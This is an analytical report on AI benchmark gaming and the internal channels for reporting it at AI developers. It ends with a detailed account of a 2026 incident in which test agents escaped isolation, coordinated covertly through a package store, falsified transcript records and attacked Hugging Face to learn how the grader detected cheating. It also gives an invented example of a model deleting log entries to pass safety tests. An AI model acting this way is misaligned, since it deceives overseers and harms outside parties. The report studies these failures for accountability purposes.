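| Variants tested | 1 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 27 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
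| c(n) | 0 | 0.56 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.00 | 2.25 |

By luck alone, the best of 27 variants scores on average about two standard deviations above the mean. A single variant has about a 2.3% chance of scoring that high, but the chance that at least one of 27 does is 46%. Going from one variant to ten raises the average best score more than three times as much as going from ten to 27.

Singh and colleagues tested the effect on the real leaderboard by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other companies' models ranked between them. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the difference is statistical noise, because the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlap. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes the best of many scores is exploiting noise.

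LMArena had a better case on the size of the effect. The researchers' simulation gave large gains, but the paper reports them inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena replied that the simulated gain depends on how much the variants' scores spread, and that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. By LMArena's own analysis, testing 50 variants adds about 11 points once each has 3,000 votes. If that figure is for equally good variants, the standard deviation of their scores is about five points, and the best of 27 would gain about ten. If the wider margins in Cohere's test are the usual 95% intervals, they imply a standard deviation of about ten points, which would double the gain to about twenty.

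On the usual scale for such scores, a lead of ten or twenty points means winning 51% to 53% of votes, excluding ties. A user would hardly notice the difference, but it can move a model up several places where the leaderboard is crowded, and companies advertise their rankings.

LMArena also argues that the bias disappears as new visitors vote. If the score pools old and new votes, an 11-point bonus built up over 3,000 votes falls to about 5.5 points after another 3,000 and to about one point after 30,000 more. The bonus is therefore largest around launch, when the developer issues its press release. For providers that had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena promised to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. It did not adopt the researchers' main proposal to publish every variant's score and allow no retractions.

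Developers have an innocent reason to test many variants, as LMArena points out. Variants usually differ in quality, so releasing the best one gives users a better model. Willison still found LMArena's first response disappointing because it did not address companies that quietly drop their lower scores. The innocent explanation is also weaker for Llama 4, because the model that earned the score was not the one developers could download. Luck is unlikely to explain much of Maverick's fall to 32nd either. Around Cohere's entries, one place on the leaderboard was worth about four points. If the spacing was similar near the top, thirty places would amount to over 100 points, so the tuning for conversation probably accounts for most of the drop.

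Outsiders don't know how many scores Meta compared. Singh and colleagues never saw the private variants' scores, so they could show that Meta had the opportunity to choose the best of 27 variants, but not that it did.

The study also found that companies gain an advantage when they enter more models or LMArena shows their models more often, because they see more of the questions visitors ask. Some of these questions recur, and 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in one small model's fine-tuning from nothing to 70%, its win rate against a Llama model rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions taken from the Arena. Its score on a general knowledge benchmark fell slightly. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses a model as judge and cannot stand in for votes by people. The experiment still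 shows that a developer can fit a model to a test's style without training on the test, so a denial like Al-Dahle's does not rule out this kind of fitting.

The researchers had their own interest in the outcome. Cohere had entered models on the leaderboard, and the study began because one of them seemed to appear in too few battles. The team asked LMArena about this in November 2024 and learned during the discussions that some providers were testing several variants privately. LMArena says its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any provider may test as many variants as its capacity allows. It also says it had evaluated nine pre-release models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues disclose Cohere's entries and say four of its private variants were part of their experiments.

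### FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model and advertised its score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI had commissioned from expert mathematicians. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) recounts that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's creation and that the two organisations had agreed to keep their partnership secret until o3 came out. OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train on the problems.

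Epoch AI acknowledged OpenAI's funding at about the time of the o3 announcement. In January 2025, one of Epoch AI's contractors complained on LessWrong that many of the people who wrote problems had not known of OpenAI's involvement. TechCrunch covered the complaint in *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025). Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, conceded that it had been a mistake not to be more open. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to the problems, and said that Epoch AI was keeping a separate set that OpenAI had not seen. An OpenAI researcher, Nat McAleese, denied on X that the company had used FrontierMath data to guide o3's development.

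Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems or that its access raised o3's score. A secret sponsor's access to the questions is good reason to discount a score until someone checks it on unseen problems, but the score may still be accurate. Branford and Kraft, who group the case with Llama 4 as a warning sign of manipulation, go too far in arguing that such a deal invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation. The verbal promise was a poor safeguard mainly because OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so no outsider could check whether the company had kept its word.

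Access to the questions can help a developer even if it keeps a promise not to train on them. It could run several versions of a model on the problems and announce the best, which would introduce the selection effect described above, or it could write similar problems to train on.

### A developer that audits the test

Developers themselves sometimes expose flaws in benchmarks. In 2026 OpenAI published audits that found flaws in two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. The company was partly correcting its own work, because it had helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having programmers screen out faulty tasks from the original SWE-bench.

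Staff at a developer are well placed to find flaws in a benchmark because they run it on many models and can read the transcripts of failures. If several strong models fail a task with programs that look correct, the task's tests may be at fault. Such faults make scores too low, while leaked solutions make them too high, so the net effect on any one company's score can go either way.

This kind of audit is much easier for a company to publish than the facts about Llama 4 would have been, because it criticises a test that all its rivals also use and accuses nobody of misconduct. It also doesn't cover how a developer prepared for the test. Branford and Kraft report a suspicion that developers choose training examples closely resembling the tasks in SWE-bench, which would have an effect similar to memorisation. Fixing every faulty task in the benchmark would not reveal this, and checking for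 it would require examining the developer's training data.

### Who spoke, and through which channel

The cases differ most in how long the information took to come out:

| What came out | Who already knew | Who made it public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned Maverick on LMArena | Staff at Meta | Outside researchers reading Meta's documentation, then the press | Two days or less after release |
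| Alleged training on test sets (denied, unproven) | Unknown | Anonymous author on a forum | One day after release |
| Different Llama 4 models for different benchmarks | Staff at Meta | LeCun, in a newspaper interview | Nine months after release |
| Private variants on LMArena | LMArena and the companies testing them | Singh and colleagues, in a paper | About five months after they first learned of the practice |
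| OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath | OpenAI and Epoch AI | Epoch AI, then its contractor on a forum | About six weeks after the benchmark appeared |
| Flaws in the SWE-bench benchmarks | OpenAI's auditors | OpenAI | Over a year after SWE-bench Verified appeared |

The quickest discovery came from somebody reading a fact that Meta itself had published. Where the company had published nothing, outsiders depended on an insider willing to talk. LeCun could talk at fairly low risk because he was famous and already leaving. An engineer with a career ahead of them would have had to consider whether any law protected them.

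None of these cases is known to have surfaced through an internal report. The closest is the anonymous post about Llama 4. If its author did resign in protest and ask to be left off the technical report, someone at Meta received an objection, but the post is the only evidence of this. LeCun says that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was "really upset" and lost confidence in everyone involved. He doesn't say how Zuckerberg found out, and it may have been from the news. OpenAI conducted its audits itself, and nothing public indicates that an employee's complaint prompted them.

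This silence is weak evidence about how often employees object. A successful internal report usually stays private. In the example of the 40 copied answers, if the reviewer had complained and the manager had agreed to announce 72%, outsiders would have seen an ordinary score. An unsuccessful report may stay private too, since the company has little reason to reveal that it ignored a warning, and the employee may have signed a confidentiality agreement. If each internal report had a 5% chance of ever becoming public, there would be about a 60% chance (0.95 to the power of ten) that none of ten reports did. Industries in which courts and regulators have opened the files on falsified tests provide better evidence of how often someone had objected first.

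It is also possible that few people complained because few saw anything wrong. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng et al., 2025) observes that selective reporting of results often falls within the field's current norms. An engineer who watched a team enter its best variant on a leaderboard may have regarded that as normal practice, and LMArena's rules allowed it. If anyone at Meta did object before the release, the company still included the score of 1417 in its announcement.

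## What internal channels do AI developers offer for such reports?

An engineer who objects to a misleading score can usually tell her manager, write to a compliance team or use an anonymous hotline. The company's reporting policy determines what happens next, but few of these policies are public. OpenAI first published its policy in October 2024. Earlier that year, it had been criticized for making departing staff sign non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested equity, according to The Information. Anthropic published a policy in December 2025 that covers only breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

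Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published at most fragments of information about their internal reporting channels, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence for the index until 3 June 2026. Much of what outsiders know about these channels comes from the three companies' answers to the institute's surveys, and the institute cannot verify those answers.

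| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Yes | Yes, for RSP breaches only | No, only Google's Code of Conduct | No, only a code of conduct and a harassment policy | No |
| Who may report | Staff, interns, contractors and other service providers | Staff and board members, apparently also research partners | Staff and extended workforce | Staff and a wide circle of others, by the index's scoring | Employees |
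| Subjects | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Suspected breaches of the RSP | Breaches of the code, and AI risks by its survey answers | Breaches of the code; a protocol on AI risk is in preparation | Disclosed only in a survey |
| Who receives the report | Manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, security investigators or hotline | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report concerns that officer | Several internal channels | Under the planned protocol: the governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk | A designated role, disclosed only in a survey |
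| Anonymous reports | Yes, with replies | Yes, with replies | No credit in the index for two-way anonymity | Yes, under the planned protocol | No credit in the index |
| Route to the board | Audit Committee or safety committee, at the company's discretion | No credit in the index for a separate channel on executives | Full credit in the index for such a channel | No credit | No credit |

All five companies say they forbid retaliation, though xAI has said so only in a survey answer. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), xAI said it keeps its policy private because it "only applies to xAI employees". This is a weak reason, since companies write nearly all such policies for their own employees, and OpenAI still publishes its policy.

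Meta's planned protocol would send every report to the Chief AI Officer, among others. An engineer complaining about one of that officer's decisions would need another channel.

### OpenAI's two tracks

In the version of its Raising Concerns Policy dated 12 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) separates "misconduct" from "AI safety concerns". Anyone who works for the company may raise either, but the two kinds of report lead to different procedures:

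| | AI safety concern | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Gaps in testing or launch processes; noncompliance with the safety framework | Fraud; harassment; intentional breach of a policy on safe testing |
| Usual first step | Discussion with colleagues | Manager, Compliance, HR, Legal or hotline |
| What reviewers try to establish | Whether the right people decided on sufficient information | Whether anyone broke a law or company policy |
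| Who leads | Compliance, with subject experts | An investigation team, after a check for conflicts of interest |
| Time limits | None given | Acknowledgement within two business days and an update within 30 days, as targets |
| Board committee | Safety and Security Committee, "as appropriate" | Audit Committee, depending on seriousness |

OpenAI states that its review of a safety concern is not a formal investigation. Compliance may conclude that the matter is a business or policy decision that the appropriate people have made or are making. Otherwise, it may take the concern to senior leadership, the board's committee or the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that advises on safety decisions. OpenAI's leaders can override that group, a power the Future of Life Institute recommends removing.

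A breach of the safety framework can fall on either track, depending on whether it was deliberate. That test is hard to apply to reports of gamed evaluations, because a transcript usually shows what the model did but not what a manager knew when the score was released.

OpenAI's fairly broad definition of retaliation includes dismissal, demotion and subtler treatment such as deliberately isolating the person who spoke up, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". A manager who wanted to punish an employee for speaking up could do it through a poor review, and the employee would then have to show that the review was not honest. For some types of cases, including retaliation, OpenAI may check on the employee 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes, but annual reviews and share grants can fall well outside that window.

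The promise may also be hard to enforce. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, points out that an internal policy creates no enforceable right unless the company explicitly makes it binding. American technology companies normally employ people "at will", which means the company can dismiss them without giving a reason. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) finds no binding language in OpenAI's document that goes beyond what statutes already guarantee.

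OpenAI also tells its staff that they may go to a regulator, a legislature or the police at any time without notifying the company. But it lists media leaks among its examples of misconduct, and only an appendix for the EU describes limited circumstances in which the law may protect a public disclosure.

### Anthropic's process for RSP breaches

Under Anthropic's published policy, an employee who suspects a breach of the RSP reports it to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan when the policy came out. Employees can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting service. Reports about the officer go to Anthropic's president, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). The policy also seems to allow reports from research partners and organisations that test Anthropic's models, which could matter when an outside tester spots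 something staff have missed.

Because the recipient knows the framework, he should understand a technical complaint without a long explanation. But he is also responsible for how the company applies the framework, so some reports will question decisions he took part in or approved.

Other violations of law or company rules fall under separate Anthropic policies, which were not public when AIWI wrote. An engineer with a complaint about a score therefore has to work out whether the score counts towards the RSP. The published process applies if the score supports a decision about a dangerous capability, but probably not if it appears only in an announcement about coding ability.

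Anthropic committed to monitoring compliance with the policy and to internal and external reviews, which AIWI calls a first among frontier developers. It had earlier given METR some informal information about use of the channel. AIWI would like to see regular figures on the number of reports and their outcomes, like those some large companies in other industries publish.

### One report, step by step

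Suppose a developer reports in a system card that its new model passed 190 of 200 safety tests, or 95%, and that its release rule required 90%. In each test, the model must repair a simulated server without opening forbidden files, and the grader then checks the server's access log. While reading transcripts for another project, an engineer notices that in one run the model opened a forbidden file and deleted the log entry that recorded it. She searches the other passing runs and finds the same behaviour in 30 of them.

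She begins by putting together the evidence. She needs the identifiers of the 30 runs, the commands that opened the file and altered the log, the version of the grader, and the sentence in the system card that gives the 95%. She should explain how she searched, so that a colleague can repeat the search and look for runs she missed. She should also work out the score under each way of treating the runs:

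| Treatment of the 30 runs | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count as passes (as published) | 190 / 200 | 95% |
| Discard | 160 / 170 | 94% |
| Count as failures | 160 / 200 | 80% |

A person making a report is safest leaving the transcripts where they are and referring to them by identifier. OpenAI, for instance, treats taking documents outside its IT system as theft unless the law protects it. She should also ask early on that nobody delete the runs.

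Her easiest route is to report a technical problem to the team that maintains the test. They move the log to a place the model can't reach and rerun the 200 tests. If the model had tampered with a real server, the security team would also write an incident report. She doesn't have to accuse a colleague, and the people involved understand the problem at once. They may finish within days, but the system card still gives the 95% figure.

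When she asks for a correction, more people have a stake in the answer. The evaluation team may welcome a better test but not want to explain why nobody read the runs before release. The sales staff have customers who relied on the card. The company's lawyers may dislike admitting an error, but they may dislike a known false statement even more. Regulators and customers have the clearest interest in an accurate figure but don't know that anyone is discussing it.

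A manager might then suggest discarding the disputed runs. The score would fall by only one point and stay above the release rule, so a correction would hardly seem worth the trouble. Discarding them would be wrong because the model opened the forbidden files in those runs, which is exactly what the test was meant to catch. Testers do sometimes discard runs, but for a different reason, when a fault has spoiled them. The correct score is 80%, which is below the release rule. If the engineer reports only that "some runs are invalid", without the three calculations, the report could easily go no further.

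If she works at OpenAI, she can now take it to Compliance as an AI safety concern. Compliance will consult subject experts, and the people who know this test best are those who built it and published its result. OpenAI's policy does not require the experts to come from another team. The safety track is much better suited to mistakes than to deliberate deception, because the outcome may depend on what the people who approved the release knew. If they had never heard of the 30 runs, the procedure ought to work well. If they did know and published 95% anyway, Compliance could find that the right people made an informed decision and close the matter.

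To report deception, she needs the misconduct track, where the 30 transcripts are not enough evidence. She would need something like a message from before the release in which a manager acknowledged the runs and told the team to keep the score. Naming the rule the manager broke would help, but a company may never have written down how to count a run in which the model cheated. Her case would be stronger if the 90% requirement were part of the company's safety framework. The investigators would interview people and look for messages she cannot see, then discuss their findings with HR and report to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome.

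Reporting misconduct is slower and more hostile than filing a bug report because it names someone who may lose their job. Colleagues who would gladly have helped fix the log may become witnesses, and some will wonder whether they should have noticed the runs themselves. An engineer could reasonably start with a bug report and keep a dated record of her request for a correction. If the company refuses, the refusal shows that someone there knew about the problem.

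The contents of an anonymous report can suggest who wrote it. OpenAI says it cannot use its hotline's metadata to identify anyone and can exchange messages with an anonymous reporter. But if only five people had reason to read the transcripts a report describes, and one of them had already asked for a correction, that employee's manager can guess who wrote the report.

At Anthropic, the same engineer could go to the Responsible Scaling Officer if the score was part of an assessment under the RSP. At Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, she could look up the internal policy, but nobody outside the company could tell her in advance how well it would work for her.

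### What the ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute scored nine companies from 0 to 10 on each of 29 items for the policy ratings in its index. It took the items from international standards for whistleblowing systems and added some specific to AI. It gave 0 where it had no information. The categories in the table below count equally towards the overall score.

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
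|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Channels and coverage | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigation | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Running and checking the system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AI-specific provisions | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 0 |

Small differences at the top of this ranking mean little. OpenAI received 0 for anonymous two-way reporting, although its policy plainly provides for it. Full marks on that item would raise its score to 5.6, the same as Google DeepMind's. But OpenAI also received full marks for acknowledging reports promptly and giving feedback within three months, although it sets those time limits only for reports of misconduct, not for safety concerns. Without those marks, its score would be about 4.6.

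Google DeepMind's high score is based largely on the company's own survey answers. Its policy may be as good as the company claims, but researchers and people considering a job at Google cannot read it to check.

The most relevant of the 29 items concerns reports that a company has deceived outside evaluators, regulators or the public, suppressed safety results or disclosed risks inadequately. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta scored 10 for protecting such reports, and OpenAI scored 2. This looks like a real gap, because OpenAI's examples of safety concerns include weak testing and noncompliance with its framework but not misleading accounts of test results. An employee could still report such an account, since OpenAI welcomes concerns that its examples don't cover.

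Every company except Meta scored 0 throughout the category on running and checking the system, which includes measuring how well the channel works, keeping secure records and having an outsider certify the system. Meta received full marks for training its staff. The institute describes Meta's scores as reasonable but considers them undermined by the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement against a former director. In the wider category of governance and accountability, which also covers corporate structure and past treatment of dissenters, the institute's expert panel gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F.

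AIWI had assessed OpenAI's first, three-page policy and sent the company 13 recommendations. In a preliminary assessment of the 13-page revision, AIWI found that it significantly or partly addressed eight of them, including three of the five AIWI considered critical, though OpenAI told AIWI that the revision was already under way when the recommendations arrived. According to AIWI, the policy still lacks an appeal procedure, evidence that Compliance is independent of Legal and HR, and any measurement of how well the channel works. AIWI also notes that OpenAI does not commit in the policy to the monthly updates that California requires for reports made through the anonymous channel mandated by the state.

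The two assessments disagree about whether OpenAI offers a separate channel for complaints against senior leaders. The institute gave OpenAI full marks for having one, while AIWI found no commitment to one. AIWI's reading fits the text better, because OpenAI promises a check for conflicts of interest and may inform a board committee, but does not tell employees how to reach that committee themselves. The two bodies disagree even though they are not fully independent of each other. AIWI supported the institute's research on these policies and used data from an earlier index in its own assessment.

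A third rating, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025), scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the researchers measured the companies against the practice of much older industries. A company that combined the best practices already in use among the twelve would score 54%.

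The median score for risk governance, which includes risk culture and board oversight, was 20%, while combining the best practices among the twelve would score 75%. Only Anthropic described in detail a role resembling an executive risk officer. Three others mentioned something similar, but not OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI. Stelling and colleagues scored whether a framework contains a commitment, and acknowledge that documented commitments may not match what a company does. Their scores are also of little use for judging a reporting policy that a company keeps in a separate document, as OpenAI does.

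### Whether staff know the channels

AIWI's appeal to the companies, *Call on AI Companies*, reports that many current and former insiders AIWI interviewed did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One said, "I'm not well-informed about our company's whistleblowing procedures". People who agree to talk to a campaign for better whistleblowing are probably more dissatisfied than their colleagues, so the interviews show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

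AIWI has since designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University that could give a better answer. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what concerns employees know of, what would stop them from speaking up and which channels they could use. AIWI was still recruiting participants when it described the survey, so it had no sample size or results yet, but it promised to publish a report.

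Even if many people respond, the share of respondents who don't know their policy may differ from the share in the workforce, because respondents choose to take part. They can also leave out their employer's name, and AIWI does not intend to compare companies. If 60% of respondents did not know their policy, a reader could not tell whether the problem was at all six companies or mainly at two.

AIWI also has to check that anonymous respondents work at these companies. It plans to recruit through trusted routes, ask about details only an insider would know, and look for odd patterns in how people complete the form. It says it will look for these patterns by monitoring metadata on survey completion, but elsewhere on the same page it promises "no metadata collection". It probably means two different kinds of data, but the apparent contradiction might well deter a nervous employee from taking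 part.

Companies could find out much more easily than AIWI. A developer can ask every employee once a year whether they know where to report a misleading test result, and publish the percentage who do. It could also submit a harmless report as a trial and measure how long a reply takes.

### The case for reporting inside, and the case against

OpenAI argues that safety concerns are often best discussed in the ordinary course of work, because judging them takes a lot of context. The invented case supports this, since the engineer's colleagues can open the transcripts, understand the altered log and rerun the tests within days, while a regulator might need weeks to learn what the test measures. An internal report can also arrive before the score goes out, when it is still easy to correct.

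The companies' other main argument is the need for secrecy. OpenAI (2026) distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, which it still forbids except in legally protected disclosures, and cites the importance of its technology to national security. This worry is partly justified for evaluations, since a transcript from a cyber test may contain a working attack. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* adds that executives fear their companies will become unmanageable if employees can release documents whenever they disagree with a decision. But these concerns don't justify hiding the reporting policy itself, which contains no model weights or attack code. One AI company nevertheless sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign to have such policies published. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, declined to name the company because he still hoped to work with it.

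Critics argue that internal channels serve the company first. The National Whistleblower Center, an American nonprofit, generally advises insiders to avoid these channels, especially when the legal department handles reports, because company lawyers owe their duty to the company. OpenAI's decision to put Compliance in charge partly addresses this objection, but employees can also report misconduct to Legal.

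The critics also point to retaliation. AIWI cites US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) figures showing that 75% of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported internally, as had 95% of those in documented retaliation cases. The 75% figure covers only successful cases, which are a small selection of all reports. If 75% of all whistleblowers reported internally first, retaliation would be about six times as common among them as among the rest (95/75 divided by 5/25). If 90% did, which is quite possible, it would be about twice as common.

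Some of the remaining difference exists because an employer can hardly punish a report it doesn't know about. This doesn't reassure someone deciding whether to report, because the risk is that the employer will find out. But it suggests that protecting a reporter's identity matters more than whether the first report is made inside or outside the company. AIWI recommends talking to an independent lawyer before escalating a serious concern internally.

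James Ball, a journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers, writes in Transformer that they usually raise a concern informally several times, then try the official channel, and go to the press only when both have failed. AIWI counted sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists. If Ball's experience holds for AI companies, insiders had already raised many of those concerns with someone at the company who could have acted on them.

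## What happened to the warnings inside OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-hosting site. They were trying to cheat on the test. Some OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble about six weeks earlier, and staff investigated another sign two weeks before the break-in. No other public case shows in such detail what people at a developer knew about evaluation gaming before it did harm.

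Most of that detail comes from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August 2026. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which describes what the agents did and why. Two of the three work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's response from their investigation, so they did not check its account of what its staff decided.

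### What the agents wanted

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a particular security flaw. The agent must use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI had switched off the cyber safeguards to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

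Some of the tasks are impossible because the flaw does not lead to the flag. Agents given these tasks rarely gave up. They looked for other ways to get a passing score, and some found that they could leave messages for each other in an internal store of software packages they all used, although OpenAI had meant them to work in isolation. Between 8 and 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

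Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. Submitting these flags would have earned them a perfect score, because OpenAI's grader did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. But the agents had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed that the grader would read their transcripts and fail anyone who had cheated. They therefore put most of their effort into making a cheat look like an honest solution. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked.

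The outside investigators' explanation fits the evidence better than OpenAI's, since agents that could already generate every flag had little reason to steal the solutions. OpenAI's explanation, that the agents were looking for the solutions online, is simpler and describes a familiar kind of reward hacking.

If the agents had not been mistaken about how the grader worked, they might have submitted their flags and left Hugging Face alone, and OpenAI would have received an inflated measure of their hacking ability. ExploitGym scores may already be somewhat inflated. Its developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, which would be about 270 to 360 of the 898 tasks, yet OpenAI found only 198 tasks that no model had ever solved. Either the estimate is too high or models have passed at least 70 tasks in an unintended way, and the grader's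 results alone are not enough to determine which.

Staff who read the transcripts could also have been misled. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, an agent had at some point made the record show a different action or result from the real one. The cases they found were small experiments that were easy to spot, and the preparations were visible earlier in the same transcript. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors see. Both accounts can be true if the logs accurately recorded a false output, but a reviewer who skipped the earlier part of the transcript could still have believed that output.

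### Three signs in six weeks

Agents first got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. OpenAI's report describes three earlier occasions on which its staff noticed something wrong:

| Date | What staff saw | What they did | Days before the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Nothing that OpenAI has described | About 46 |
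| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning the internal network | Investigated, and advised that the test need not stop | 14 |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the software store | Shut the store down, rebuilt it and restarted cyber tests on 7 July | 6 |

The message board began on 12 May, during training, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own. A team at OpenAI saw this about two weeks later, but OpenAI does not say which team it was or whether it told anyone.

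Staff may not have considered how leaving the board in place could affect models still in training. The agents that built a new board in July had been in training while the old one, and the unintended route to the internet, still worked. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that the model had increasingly probed its surroundings for unintended tools, and that training had sometimes rewarded it for doing so. An ordinary bug report in May might have led OpenAI to close this loophole before the model learned more from it. The model probably would still have probed for unintended tools, because it had found other loopholes too.

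On 27 June, responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and recognised that agents were using the software store to exchange messages and to get into other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that nobody needed to stop the run, and OpenAI has not published their reasons. Agents had gained administrator control of the store on 26 June, but responders discovered this only on 5 July, after the agents' heavy use crashed the store.

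OpenAI then quickly took the store offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the route they had used and told the software's maker about the flaw. This was a sound response to a security bug. But the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant, so nobody in that group was asking why the model behaved this way. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet through a different, previously unknown flaw and set up another message board.

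As with the exposed answer file in the earlier example, engineers fixed the bug in the store without addressing the larger problem. OpenAI then put the same model back into a test full of impossible tasks.

OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. After Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected. A new alert on 19 July led responders to stop the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation. OpenAI announced its agents' involvement on 21 July.

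### The emails to executives

The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, published on 29 September 2026, reports a separate warning, which two employees emailed to senior executives months before the attack. They were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures in response.

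The newspaper saw the messages, so this is much stronger evidence than the anonymous post about Llama 4. It did not publish them in full, so outsiders can't tell how specific the employees were or whether they knew about the message board. "Months before" could mean that they wrote before anyone had seen the board. The claim that nothing changed afterwards is based only on the two employees' word.

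However, their main complaint was accurate. OpenAI acknowledges in its own report that its chain-of-thought monitoring had focused mainly on internal coding work and less on research workloads, such as the tests that went wrong. After the attack, OpenAI extended this monitoring to training runs and evaluations of its most capable models, which at least partly met the employees' request.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told The New York Times that the company takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. But the employees had already reached people with the authority to act, and a formal channel probably would not have achieved more. Compliance might well have concluded that the right people had made an informed decision to keep to the schedule.

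Staff had also complained about security more generally. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that some raised concerns internally before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. A test environment depends on ordinary security to contain its agents, so these complaints are relevant even though they were not warnings about evaluation gaming.

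### Where the warnings stopped

Detection was slow mainly at the beginning and the end. Two weeks passed between the first message in May and the first sighting by staff, and the second board ran for eleven days before the alert of 19 July. Counting incidents each week would not have helped much, because in the training run that OpenAI reviewed, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level while the more serious kind rose sharply.

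Staff had noticed the behaviour by 27 June but had difficulty recognising its significance. An agent taking a hacking test is supposed to attack things, so an alert that it is scanning a network may look like a normal part of the exercise, especially to responders used to false alarms. This is a guess about the on-call staff's thinking, but it would explain why they identified the behaviour correctly and still let the run continue. A security responder may also see an unauthorised message board as a fault in the software store, while an alignment researcher would be more likely to ask why agents that were supposed to work alone had started recruiting each other.

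On 5 and 6 July, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know the board existed, although one team had known about it since late May and the on-call responders since 27 June. The leaders handled the crash as a server compromise. The earlier sightings would have shown them a six-week pattern of agents evading their restrictions and given them a much better reason to delay the restart.

It is less clear who could have stopped the test. OpenAI writes that on-call staff "advised" that stopping was not required, which leaves open whether they could have ordered a stop themselves. In its plan of action, OpenAI promises to clarify who may pause an activity, isolate a system or approve a restart, and to build tools for halting a whole category of evaluations at once. This suggests that the authority and the means were not already clear. Even after OpenAI decided to shut down the research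 model and its close relatives, it did not report all their workloads stopped until 23 July, and it found another copy still running on 29 July.

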